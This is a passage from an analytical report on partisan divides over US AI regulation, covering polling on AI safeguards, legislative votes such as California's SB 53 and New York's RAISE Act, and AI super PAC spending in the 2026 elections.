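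Tesla's rivals gained as many customers nationally as it lost, but this is compatible with the surveys because those rivals included conventional hybrids, which burn gasoline. When Gillingham and colleagues looked at California alone and left conventional hybrids out, they found a clear drop in Tesla sales and almost no offsetting rise in sales of other electric cars and plug-in hybrids. They estimate that the state would otherwise have been on course to meet its 2026 target for zero-emission vehicles. The California estimate rests on much less data than the national one, but it fits the surveys, and some people who turned away from Musk seem to have turned away from electric cars too.

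Conservatives' indifference to Teslas is harder to explain if people simply follow leaders they like. PsyPost's *Elon Musk's political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals* reports that the researchers suggest negative associations count for more than positive ones. On this account, liberals' dislike of Musk outweighed the appeal of an electric car, while the car's "eco-friendly" image put conservatives off more than Musk attracted them. If people react to AI rules the same way, Musk's support for a rule would do little to win over Republicans who dislike regulation, while Amodei's support might still put some of them off.

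However, Flores and colleagues measured buying intentions and Gillingham and colleagues measured sales, not opinions about policy. Neither study can show whether Democrats became less supportive of subsidies for electric cars or of limits on gasoline cars. A Democrat could sell a Tesla in protest and still vote for a candidate who promised more of both.

The party divide over electric cars also predates Musk's alliance with Trump. *Do Determinants of EV Purchase Intent vary across the Spectrum* (2025) reports that in surveys from 2021 to 2023, Democrats were between 13.9 and 15.6 points more likely than Republicans to express strong interest in buying one. The alliance did not make Republican policy more favorable to electric cars. In 2025 the Republican Congress moved to strip California of its power to set zero-emission standards and ended the federal tax credit for electric cars. Musk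 had said in 2024 that ending subsidies would help Tesla, so Congress did not clearly act against its donor's wishes. Still, a party can embrace a company's leader and remain hostile to the policies that support his industry.

### The reputations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The 2026 Axios Harris poll found a partisan gap of 12 points in OpenAI's reputation score and 1 point in Anthropic's. The average gap for the ten best-rated companies was 2.3 points, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

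The scores came out in May, but the fieldwork ran from February 13 to March 3 (Axios, 2026), so they are mostly not a reaction to Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon. Of those 19 days, 14 came before the Pentagon's deadline passed, and the last was the day before Amodei's memo leaked. Anthropic's 1-point gap therefore describes its reputation before the memo and is not evidence that the public ignored the episode.

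The scores are also imprecise. About 325 people rated each company, all of whom had said they were at least somewhat familiar with it. If 110 of them were Democrats and 110 were Republicans, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on a partisan gap would be about 5 points. Under those assumptions, OpenAI's 12-point gap is probably real, but Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction.

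Harris also changed its scoring formula in 2026, adding a measure of a company's relevance and dropping growth, innovation, values and good causes. The change moved the average company's score by only 0.1 points, but one party's score for a particular company could have moved more.

John Gerzema, chief executive of the Harris Poll, told Axios that the AI companies in the poll had "all shifted to the right" except Anthropic. In addition, 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have contributed to both changes. If so, it explains OpenAI's gap at least as much as Altman's visits to the White House or Brockman's donations, which many of the people rating the company may never have heard of.

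A damaged reputation can also recover. Tesla ranked 8th of 100 companies in 2021, 63rd in 2024 and 95th in 2025, when it came last for character, according to Axios (2025). By 2026 it was among the biggest gainers, although Carrico had warned that political labels are "very sticky". Republican raters could have produced the gain, so it doesn't prove that Democrats forgave Musk. Still, a company's reputation can change substantially within a year, while a statute normally stays in force much longer.

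### Trust in the messenger and support for the policy

An experiment could directly test whether associating an AI rule with a lab leader changes voters' support for it. Researchers would describe the same AI testing law to everyone, attribute it at random to Amodei, Musk, Trump or nobody, and then ask separately about the messenger and the law. Including Trump would show how a lab leader's influence compares with a party leader's.

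*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* uses a similar design to study solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space), another technology that few people know much about. The study compares people who heard about the technology from a member of their own party with people who heard about it from a member of the other party. Both groups rated their trust in the messenger and their support for the technology from 0 to 10.

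| | Messenger from the other party | Messenger from own party | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Republicans' trust in the messenger** | 3.04 | 4.07 | +1.03 |
| **Republicans' support for the technology** | 3.48 | 3.85 | +0.37 |
| **Democrats' trust in the messenger** | 4.51 | 5.77 | +1.26 |
| **Democrats' support for the technology** | 5.54 | 5.95 | +0.41 |

The messenger's party changed people's trust in the messenger about three times as much as it changed their support for the policy. People may distrust a company leader like Amodei or Brockman for partisan reasons and still judge a rule largely on other grounds.

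The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the choice of messenger could affect a partisan gap. If everyone heard about geoengineering from a Democrat, Democrats' support would average 5.95 and Republicans' 3.48, a gap of about 2.5 points. If everyone heard about it from a Republican, the gap would be about 1.7 points. Replacing every Democratic messenger with a Republican would remove nearly a third of the gap.

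The effect could be smaller for lab leaders, because the experiment told people the messenger's party, and many voters don't know Amodei's or Brockman's party. It could also be larger, because the experiment exposed people to a messenger only briefly, while a lab leader may argue for or against a rule for years, with politicians and partisan media repeating the leader's name.

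## Whether public opinion on AI rules has split by party

In polls about AI, the gap between Democrats and Republicans ranges from zero to 65 points, depending on the question. Voters can worry about AI without wanting a particular law, or want the law without trusting the politician who proposes it.

### Worry about AI

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Republicans used to be the more worried party. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023. By June 2025, the share had fallen to 50 percent among Republicans and risen to 51 percent among Democrats. Only 31 percent of Democrats had been more concerned than excited in 2021.

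Democrats may have become the more worried party since then, though the evidence comes from a different survey question. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October survey by a progressive polling group, in which 46 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded that AI "is not a polarized issue", but found that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

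### The amount and pace of regulation

The parties differ more clearly over how much the government should do. Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 people whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said "too little". The center repeated the question in June and July and got 80 and 58 percent, according to the August edition of its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

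Most of the other Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount. In the summer survey, only 9 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats said it had done too much. The gap is mainly between people who want more rules and people who are content with the current ones, so a campaign to repeal existing rules would start with few supporters in either party. But there were few federal rules at the time, and someone content with light regulation may still object to a strict law later.

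Later polls found smaller gaps between the parties. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 people for the University of Southern California, in which 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans said the government was doing too little. In Navigator Research's October survey, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. These gaps of 18 and 13 points don't show that the parties are converging, because the pollsters asked different questions and used different panels.

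The parties are about as far apart on the pace of AI development. In an AP-NORC poll from late September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 percent of all adults thought it was developing too slowly.

Democratic and Republican voters don't differ much on which level of government should act, although politicians in Washington have fought over whether federal law should override state AI laws. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March who should take the lead, 57 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans chose the federal government. Fifteen percent of each party chose the states, and most of the rest weren't sure.

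### Particular safeguards

The gap nearly disappears when pollsters describe a specific safeguard. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, published a poll of 1,007 likely voters. Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, gives these results:

| Measure or principle | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Gap |
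|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| Action by Congress on loss of control | 87% | 82% | 5 points |
| No building of systems until they are controllable | 84% | 83% | 1 point |
| Regulatory guardrails | 82% | 77% | 5 points |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | None |

An advocacy group has reason to ask questions that most people will answer its way, and few people object to an off switch if they aren't told of any drawbacks. But Fox News, which has a Democratic and a Republican firm run its polls together, got a similar result. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in the network's May poll, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll whose published results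 name no sponsor, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation.

Voters disagree more when safety might mean losing the United States' lead or cooperating with other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently. A domestic testing law could therefore keep the support of both parties' voters, while a treaty like the one Sanders proposed could lose many Republicans.

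Republicans may respond differently if the treaty is Trump's idea. Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, reports a poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group. In it, 77 percent supported Trump directly negotiating AI rules with China, and 89 percent agreed with his statement that advanced AI needs some safeguards. Naming Trump gives Republicans a party cue, so these answers partly measure loyalty to him. The group's announcement doesn't give the sample size either. Still, the results suggest that Republican voters' resistance to international rules isn't fixed.

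### How large a gap has to be

A poll's published margin of error usually applies to percentages of the full sample. The margin on the gap between the parties is larger, because each party is only part of the sample and both parties' percentages have sampling error.

Annenberg's survey in June and July included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans. It had a design effect of 1.67, which means that weighting the answers to match the national population left them as uncertain as answers from a simple random sample 1.67 times smaller. The margin on the gap between 80 and 58 percent works out as follows:

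1. For Democrats, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is the square root of 1.67 × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 643, or 2.04 points.
2. For Republicans, it is the square root of 1.67 × 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 515, or 2.81 points.
3. For the gap, it is the square root of 2.04² + 2.81², or 3.47 points.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent margin of error, 6.8 points.

The 22-point gap could therefore be anywhere from about 15 to 29 points, but chance alone is very unlikely to have produced it. If the same survey had found the AI Policy Institute's figures for guardrails, 82 and 77 percent, the margin would have been 6.1 points. The true gap could then have been as large as 11 points, or Republicans could have been slightly more supportive of guardrails than Democrats. The institute's sample was smaller. If it included 370 people from each party and had the same design effect, its margin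 on this gap was about 7.5 points.

Democrats probably favor AI safeguards slightly more than Republicans do. The AI Policy Institute's result on guardrails, the Fox News result and the one in *Trump and AI* show gaps of 5, 6 and 7 points in that direction. If each gap has a margin of error of 7.5 points, none is conclusive alone, but their average of 6 points has a margin of about 4.3. This is only a rough check, because the polls asked different questions. Agreement between several questions in one poll would be weaker evidence, because an unrepresentative sample of Republicans would affect every answer.

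Some pollsters publish a margin of error for each party, which makes it easier to calculate the margin on a gap between them. A post-election survey by Ipsos (2026) had a margin of 2.4 points overall, 4.3 for Democrats and 4.6 for Republicans. The margin on a partisan gap would be up to the square root of 4.3² + 4.6², or 6.3 points. Someone who relied on the overall margin would wrongly treat a gap of 5 points as well established.

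How pollsters define each group can also change the results. In May, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that 72 percent of the 115 independents in its February and March survey thought the government had done too little. The August edition also counted people who hadn't named a party as independents, which raised their number to 162 and lowered the share to 61 percent. The results for Democrats and Republicans stayed the same.

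### Opinions of Trump's AI policy

The gap between the parties is much wider when the question names a politician. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 73 percent of Democrats but only 8 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump at regulating AI. Democrats and Republicans in the same survey were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little.

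This 65-point gap was the smallest on any of the eight issues the Annenberg Public Policy Center tested, but it was only one point smaller than the gap on lowering the cost of prescription drugs. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. AI was more unusual in how many people saw no difference between the two politicians. In each party, 22 percent thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump.

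Many Republicans also haven't decided what they think of Trump's AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats approved of his performance as president, a gap of 73 points. Among the same people, 40 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats approved of his handling of AI policy, a gap of 36 points. Democrats had already applied their general view of Trump to AI, and 86 percent disapproved of his policy. Among Republicans, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent weren't sure. If most of these undecided Republicans side with the president, the gap on AI policy will come close to the gap in his overall approval.

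Voters as a whole are dissatisfied with the government's handling of AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* gives a secondhand account of another Reuters/Ipsos poll, from November, in which 26 percent of registered voters approved of Trump's handling of AI and 56 percent disapproved.

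### Which party voters trust on AI

Three polls from September differed on which party voters trusted more on AI. Republicans led by 2 points in a New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Democrats led by 2 points in the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, and by 13 points in the Quinnipiac University Poll (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026).

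Poll results differ partly because some polls make it easier than others to reject both parties. In October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) listed "neither" and "both equally" among the answers in an online survey, and 49 percent chose "neither". Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, which 13 percent did. In the April Fox News poll reported in Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026), 97 percent of voters named a party. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) grouped people who trusted neither party with those who weren't sure, for a combined 44 percent.

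The last column of this table leaves out everyone who didn't choose a party.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else | Democrats' share of those choosing a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
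| Navigator Research, October | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 26% | 19% | 55% | 58% |

Democrats got 42 percent in the Quinnipiac poll and 26 percent in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, but their share among people who chose a party was almost the same in both. Much of the difference in the parties' scores therefore comes from the answer options the polls offered.

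The Democratic lead also differs among the polls for other reasons. Democrats' share is 58 or 59 percent in three of the polls and between 49 and 53 percent in the others. Chance may account for part of this, since Rothschild notes that the Republican lead in the New York Times/Siena poll was within the margin of error. The pollsters also surveyed different populations, with Quinnipiac interviewing registered voters and AP-NORC interviewing all adults. A lasting change in opinion is less likely to explain the difference, because the September results appeared within about a month of one another.

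The polls suggest a modest Democratic advantage on AI that many voters don't feel strongly about. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also gave the party a "significant advantage" in September. But in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, more people chose "neither" on AI than on any of the other 12 issues. Only 24 percent chose it on immigration. Democrats' advantage on AI is not yet as strong as their advantage on health care, on which they led by 23 points in the same poll.

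### Trust that changes with the presidency

Some partisan gaps depend on who is in the White House. In 2024, when Biden was president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under Trump, 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats did, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

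The reversal seems to have happened quickly. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats, 54 percent, trusted the European Union to do so.

The question of whether the government has done "too little" may have the same problem, because answers can reflect people's views of the current administration as well as of the rules. A Democrat might say "too little" partly out of distrust of Trump. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, some Democrats may start saying the government is doing enough and some Republicans may stop, even if nobody has changed their mind about testing models. Questions about a specific safeguard avoid much of this problem.

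### What the timing says about lab leaders

The Brockmans' and Anthropic's large gifts can't explain why trust in government had switched between the parties by March 2025, because they came later. Musk's 2024 campaign spending and the technology companies' gifts to Trump's inaugural fund came earlier, so timing doesn't rule them out, but the change of president is a simpler explanation for the shift.

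The cause of the gap over regulation is harder to identify. The gap was already 24 points when Annenberg first asked its question, in February and March 2026. By then the Brockmans had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., and Sacks had called Anthropic's state laws "Woke AI". Without an earlier survey using the same question, nobody can tell whether the gap had grown.

Annenberg's second survey is more informative, because 1,241 people took part in both surveys. Between the two, the Pentagon dispute unfolded, AI groups spent heavily in the primaries and the government briefly shut down Anthropic's newest models. The gap between the parties over regulation went from 24 to 22 points, which gives no sign that these events pushed them apart. The survey could have missed a modest effect, though, since the margin of error on that change would have been nearly 10 points if the samples had been independent.

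The same surveys did find a large rise in opposition to new data centers nearby, from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Public opinion on an AI issue can therefore shift quickly without the parties moving apart.

Pew's question about companies offers the best evidence that lab leaders' politics matter. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats. A new president explains this gap less directly than the one over government, because elections don't change who runs these companies. Many technology executives moved closer to Trump during those two years, which may have reassured Republicans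 and alarmed Democrats. But Trump also embraced the industry, and his supporters may have followed him. Pew asked about companies in general, not about safety rules.

Most voters don't know the lab leaders who campaign hardest over AI policy. In Navigator Research's October survey, 65 percent of people were unfamiliar with Altman and 83 percent with Amodei, after a month in which both had made national news. Musk was much better known, and Republicans who viewed him favorably outnumbered those who didn't by 31 points. If any leader's politics have directly shaped many people's views on AI rules, Musk's most likely have. Altman and Amodei could still influence opinion indirectly if better-known politicians react to them.

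Trump's own effect on opinion is also hard to isolate. *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (UMass Poll, 2026) found that the share of people who thought he was handling AI poorly rose by 7 points between March and September, to 57 percent. The university published that result on September 14, the day of his "hoax" post, so the post can't have caused the rise. In October, Navigator Research found that the share of Republicans with a favorable view of AI had risen from 47 to 54 percent since September. The labs' call for a slowdown, Trump's attack on the warnings and his White House summit with technology executives all happened within a few weeks, and two monthly polls can't separate their effects. The increase also only returned Republican favorability to about its December 2025 level of 55 percent.

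## How lawmakers have voted on AI safety and what election money did

Voters in both parties back particular AI safeguards in similar numbers. Legislators could still divide over AI because they answer to party leaders, lobbyists and donors as well as the public.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in counties, cities and townships. The first covered 524 officials in spring 2022, and the second covered 504 a year later, after ChatGPT had come out.

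In 2022, 75 percent of Democratic officials and 43 percent of Republican officials agreed that the government should regulate AI. In 2023 the figures were 84 and 68 percent, so the gap halved, from 32 points to 16. Officials of both parties expected much the same harms and benefits from AI, but they disagreed more about remedies, such as stronger antitrust rules and audits of hiring software. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge of interest in regulation, though other events that year may also have moved opinion.

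These officials had little to do with frontier AI. Most thought they were unlikely to make any decision about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make one. Republican officials were already less favorable to regulation than Democrats, though they were moving toward it, before Musk's 2024 campaign spending and before the Brockmans or Anthropic had given anything to an election group, so lab leaders' party politics can't explain the 2022 gap between the parties.

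### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

The best-known vote in Congress on AI regulation rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House had passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill, by 215 to 214, with only Republican votes. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, on an amendment from the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Republicans held 53 seats, so 52 of them voted with the whole Democratic caucus.

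The vote count overstates how far the two parties agreed. The Markup (2025) reported that negotiators had tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years and limiting it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal money. Blackburn then said there were "problems with the language", and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, withdrew the compromise. Cruz himself ended up voting to remove the ban, according to PBS, but he was joining a majority that had already won, so his vote is little evidence of what he wanted.

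The vote was also about who should regulate AI, not how dangerous it is. Cantwell's examples of state laws worth protecting covered robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, Republican Thom Tillis, contradicted Trump in September 2026 by saying that AI's dangers were not a hoax.

Cruz blamed the ban's defeat partly on "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to use Democratic states' regulations to "mandate woke AI". He did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also fought the ban. One of those governors, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, celebrated by saying "This is how you take on big tech!" Sacks made the "woke AI" charge against Anthropic more than three months later. So a leading Republican was already describing state AI laws as a left-wing project before either of the AI industry's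 two main election networks existed.

### How SB 53 lost Republican votes

Republican legislators in California changed sides on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The state Senate first passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025. All ten Republicans whom Open States lists in the chamber voted for it, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

The bill they approved differed in substance from the present law. Its title, recorded in FastDemocracy's *CalCompute* (2025), referred to a public computing cluster, foundation models and whistleblowers. Amendments in the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, then added the present law's central duties, which would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

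In September the Assembly passed the amended bill 59 to 7, and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four of the Assembly's 20 Republicans as supporters: Diane Dixon, Kate Sanchez, Jeff Gonzalez and Natasha Johnson. Fourteen members didn't vote, a common way in California to withhold support without opposing a bill outright.

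The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) gives only totals for the final vote, but other votes in the same sitting suggest that it followed party lines. The chamber, which had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, also split 29 to 8 on public financing of election campaigns and on a bill about changes of name and gender, subjects on which the parties usually disagree. Most routine bills passed unanimously or nearly so. Two other bills on AI and automation also passed in that sitting: SB 11, on AI technology, by 37 to 0, and SB 7, on employers' use of automated decision systems, by 28 to 9.

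The new duties SB 53 put on companies explain the lost Republican votes better than Anthropic's endorsement, which came on September 8, a few days before these votes. SB 7 also put duties on businesses and lost about as many votes, though it concerned employers in general rather than frontier labs. This fits the finding by Jacobson and colleagues that the choice of policy tool can divide the parties. Republicans also had more familiar cues than Anthropic's. SB 53's official supporters included the California Democratic Party and the state's main labor federation, and its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce.

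### New York and the Republican states

Laws that put duties on frontier labs don't always divide legislators this way. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims to SB 53, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Even if every Democrat voted for it, at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and 16 of the 47 Republican Assembly members must have too.

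| Vote, 2025 | Result | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate, early SB 53 (May) | 37–0 | 10 of 10 |
| New York Senate, RAISE Act (June) | 58–1 | At least 17 of 22 |
| New York Assembly, RAISE Act (June) | 119–22 | At least 16 of 47 |
| US Senate, removal of the ban on state AI laws (July) | 99–1 | 52 of 53 |
| California Assembly, amended SB 53 (September) | 59–7 | 4 of 20 |
| California Senate, amended SB 53 (September) | 29–8 | Probably no more than 2 of 10 |

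The votes are weak evidence of a Republican retreat over the summer of 2025, because the table compares different bills in different legislatures. The only chamber that appears twice, the California Senate, was voting on a bill that had changed in between. New York's Republican senators may also have been more willing than California's to join a majority they couldn't defeat. Leading the Future launched in August, and the White House was by then arguing against state AI laws, so either could have had some influence. A third state, Illinois, enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. Democrats have large majorities in both chambers there too, so they could have passed it without Republican votes.

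Utah and Florida offer a different test, because Republicans hold such large majorities in both legislatures that Democrats can neither pass nor block a bill. Republicans disagreed with each other in both states in 2026, when the White House opposed a Republican legislator's AI safety bill in Utah and the AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted failed in Florida. The industry has an interest in the outcome in Florida, where Leading the Future funded a committee supporting the Republican Byron Donalds for governor, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

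In the 99 to 1 vote in 2025, Republicans only had to leave the states alone. Supporting the narrower bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on in September would be a bigger step, because they would have to vote for a federal safety rule. But Thune is the Senate Republican leader, so they could vote for it without defying their leadership.

### One network, two party arms

The two main AI election networks tried to avoid being tied to a party. Each set up one super PAC for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

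| Network | Democratic arm | Republican arm |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (favors light regulation) | Think Big | American Mission |
| Public First (favors safety rules) | Jobs and Democracy | Defending Our Values |

The arrangement helps most in primaries, where a party's own voters choose its candidate. A group run by a Republican former congressman can appeal to Republican voters while its sister group supports Democrats in other districts. Donors can also choose a side, though Jan Leike, a senior Anthropic researcher, gave to both of Public First's arms, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

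Leading the Future gave each of its two arms $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 and still had $31.5 million in hand, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A mid-2026 tally by Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political money, showed that it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. Most of the money against Democrats went into a single Democratic primary, where it couldn't have helped a Republican win, so the imbalance is weaker evidence of partisanship than it appears. The balance also varied by place. In Texas, the network had supported only Republicans by mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

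Employees' own gifts went much more to Democrats. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 direct campaign donations totaling more than $880,000, and Transformer found that the two largest recipients were Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Both are Democrats, but Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act and Wiener wrote California's SB 53, so the donors may have cared only about AI safety. OpenAI's staff gave $86,000 to Bores and $93,000 to Wiener, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Anthropic's employee-funded committee, AnthroPAC, was expected to give to both parties. Even so, a Republican who looked up which politicians AI safety researchers support would mostly find Democrats.

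### The primaries

Both networks had strong win records in the primaries. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their elections. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one.

A group's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the group can raise it by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group whose methods the AI networks borrowed. Across the 2026 campaign, including primaries, Fairshake was on the winning side in all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

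North Carolina had the race that money was most likely to have decided. Public First spent $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman, who finished the primary just over 1,000 votes ahead and facing a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). That much advertising could easily have accounted for the margin, but so could many other things.

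The one loss came in the most expensive race, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Bores was a candidate. Fortune (2026) described it as the only contest up to then in which both networks had fought. Mission Local reports that Public First funded a committee that supported Bores with $13 million, while Think Big spent $6 million against him. He lost even though his side had more money, and party loyalty could play no part because all the candidates were Democrats. Public First's support may also have hurt him. According to Transformer, opponents used it to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires, and Leading the Future's attacks had prompted some of that support.

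### The November results

By November 6, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, according to Gage. Groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million of that, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. These totals predate the committees' post-election reports, which were due on December 3.

The industry spent less partly by choice. The Leading the Future network said in April that it had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported, and it finished the campaign with over $20 million unspent. Most of its spending came before the summer, so the November results are weak evidence of what its money can do, though they are better evidence about its choice of candidates.

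The table shows the general-election candidates whom Gage singles out. It leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz (Texas), Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
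| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |

Public First's Democrats won all four of their races, and its Republicans won one of five. The network called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But both networks' Democrats won, and nearly all their Republicans in contested races lost, whatever the candidates thought about AI.

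In Florida's 25th district, the groups backed the opposite parties from usual. Public First backed Singer, the Republican, and Leading the Future backed Moskowitz, the Democrat. A voter there who knew about this spending would have associated safety rules with Republicans. Moskowitz won, as Democrats did in almost every close race.

Ricketts is the exception, and he was running against an independent, Dan Osborn. Public First can't take much credit for that win either. White reports that the crypto industry spent almost $13.5 million against Osborn because Ricketts sits on the Senate committee that oversees banking.

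### Why a wave hides the effect of money

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November. In a wave election like this one, voters across the country swing toward the same party, and the swing can be much larger than the effect of any advertising campaign. Suppose a Republican would have won 51 percent of the vote in an ordinary year. If a national swing takes away 4 points and a super PAC's advertisements add 1, the candidate gets 48 percent and loses even though the advertisements worked. A Democrat who would have had 49 percent gains 4 points from the swing and wins whether or not the advertisements helped.

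There were also too few races to show whether Public First's help made a difference. If a Republican in a contested race had a 20 percent chance of winning that night and the help raised it to 30 percent, a large effect, the network would still have had about a 53 percent chance of getting at most one win from its five candidates. If the help did nothing, that chance would be about 74 percent. The actual result, one win, is unsurprising in either case. The 20 and 30 percent figures are invented, and the calculation treats the races as independent. They aren't in a wave, and accounting for that would make the result even less informative.

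A better test would compare vote shares. If the Republicans Public First backed did 2 points better than other Republicans in similar districts, its support might have helped them even though they lost. Researchers would have to choose the comparison districts carefully, because the network may have picked unusually strong or weak candidates.

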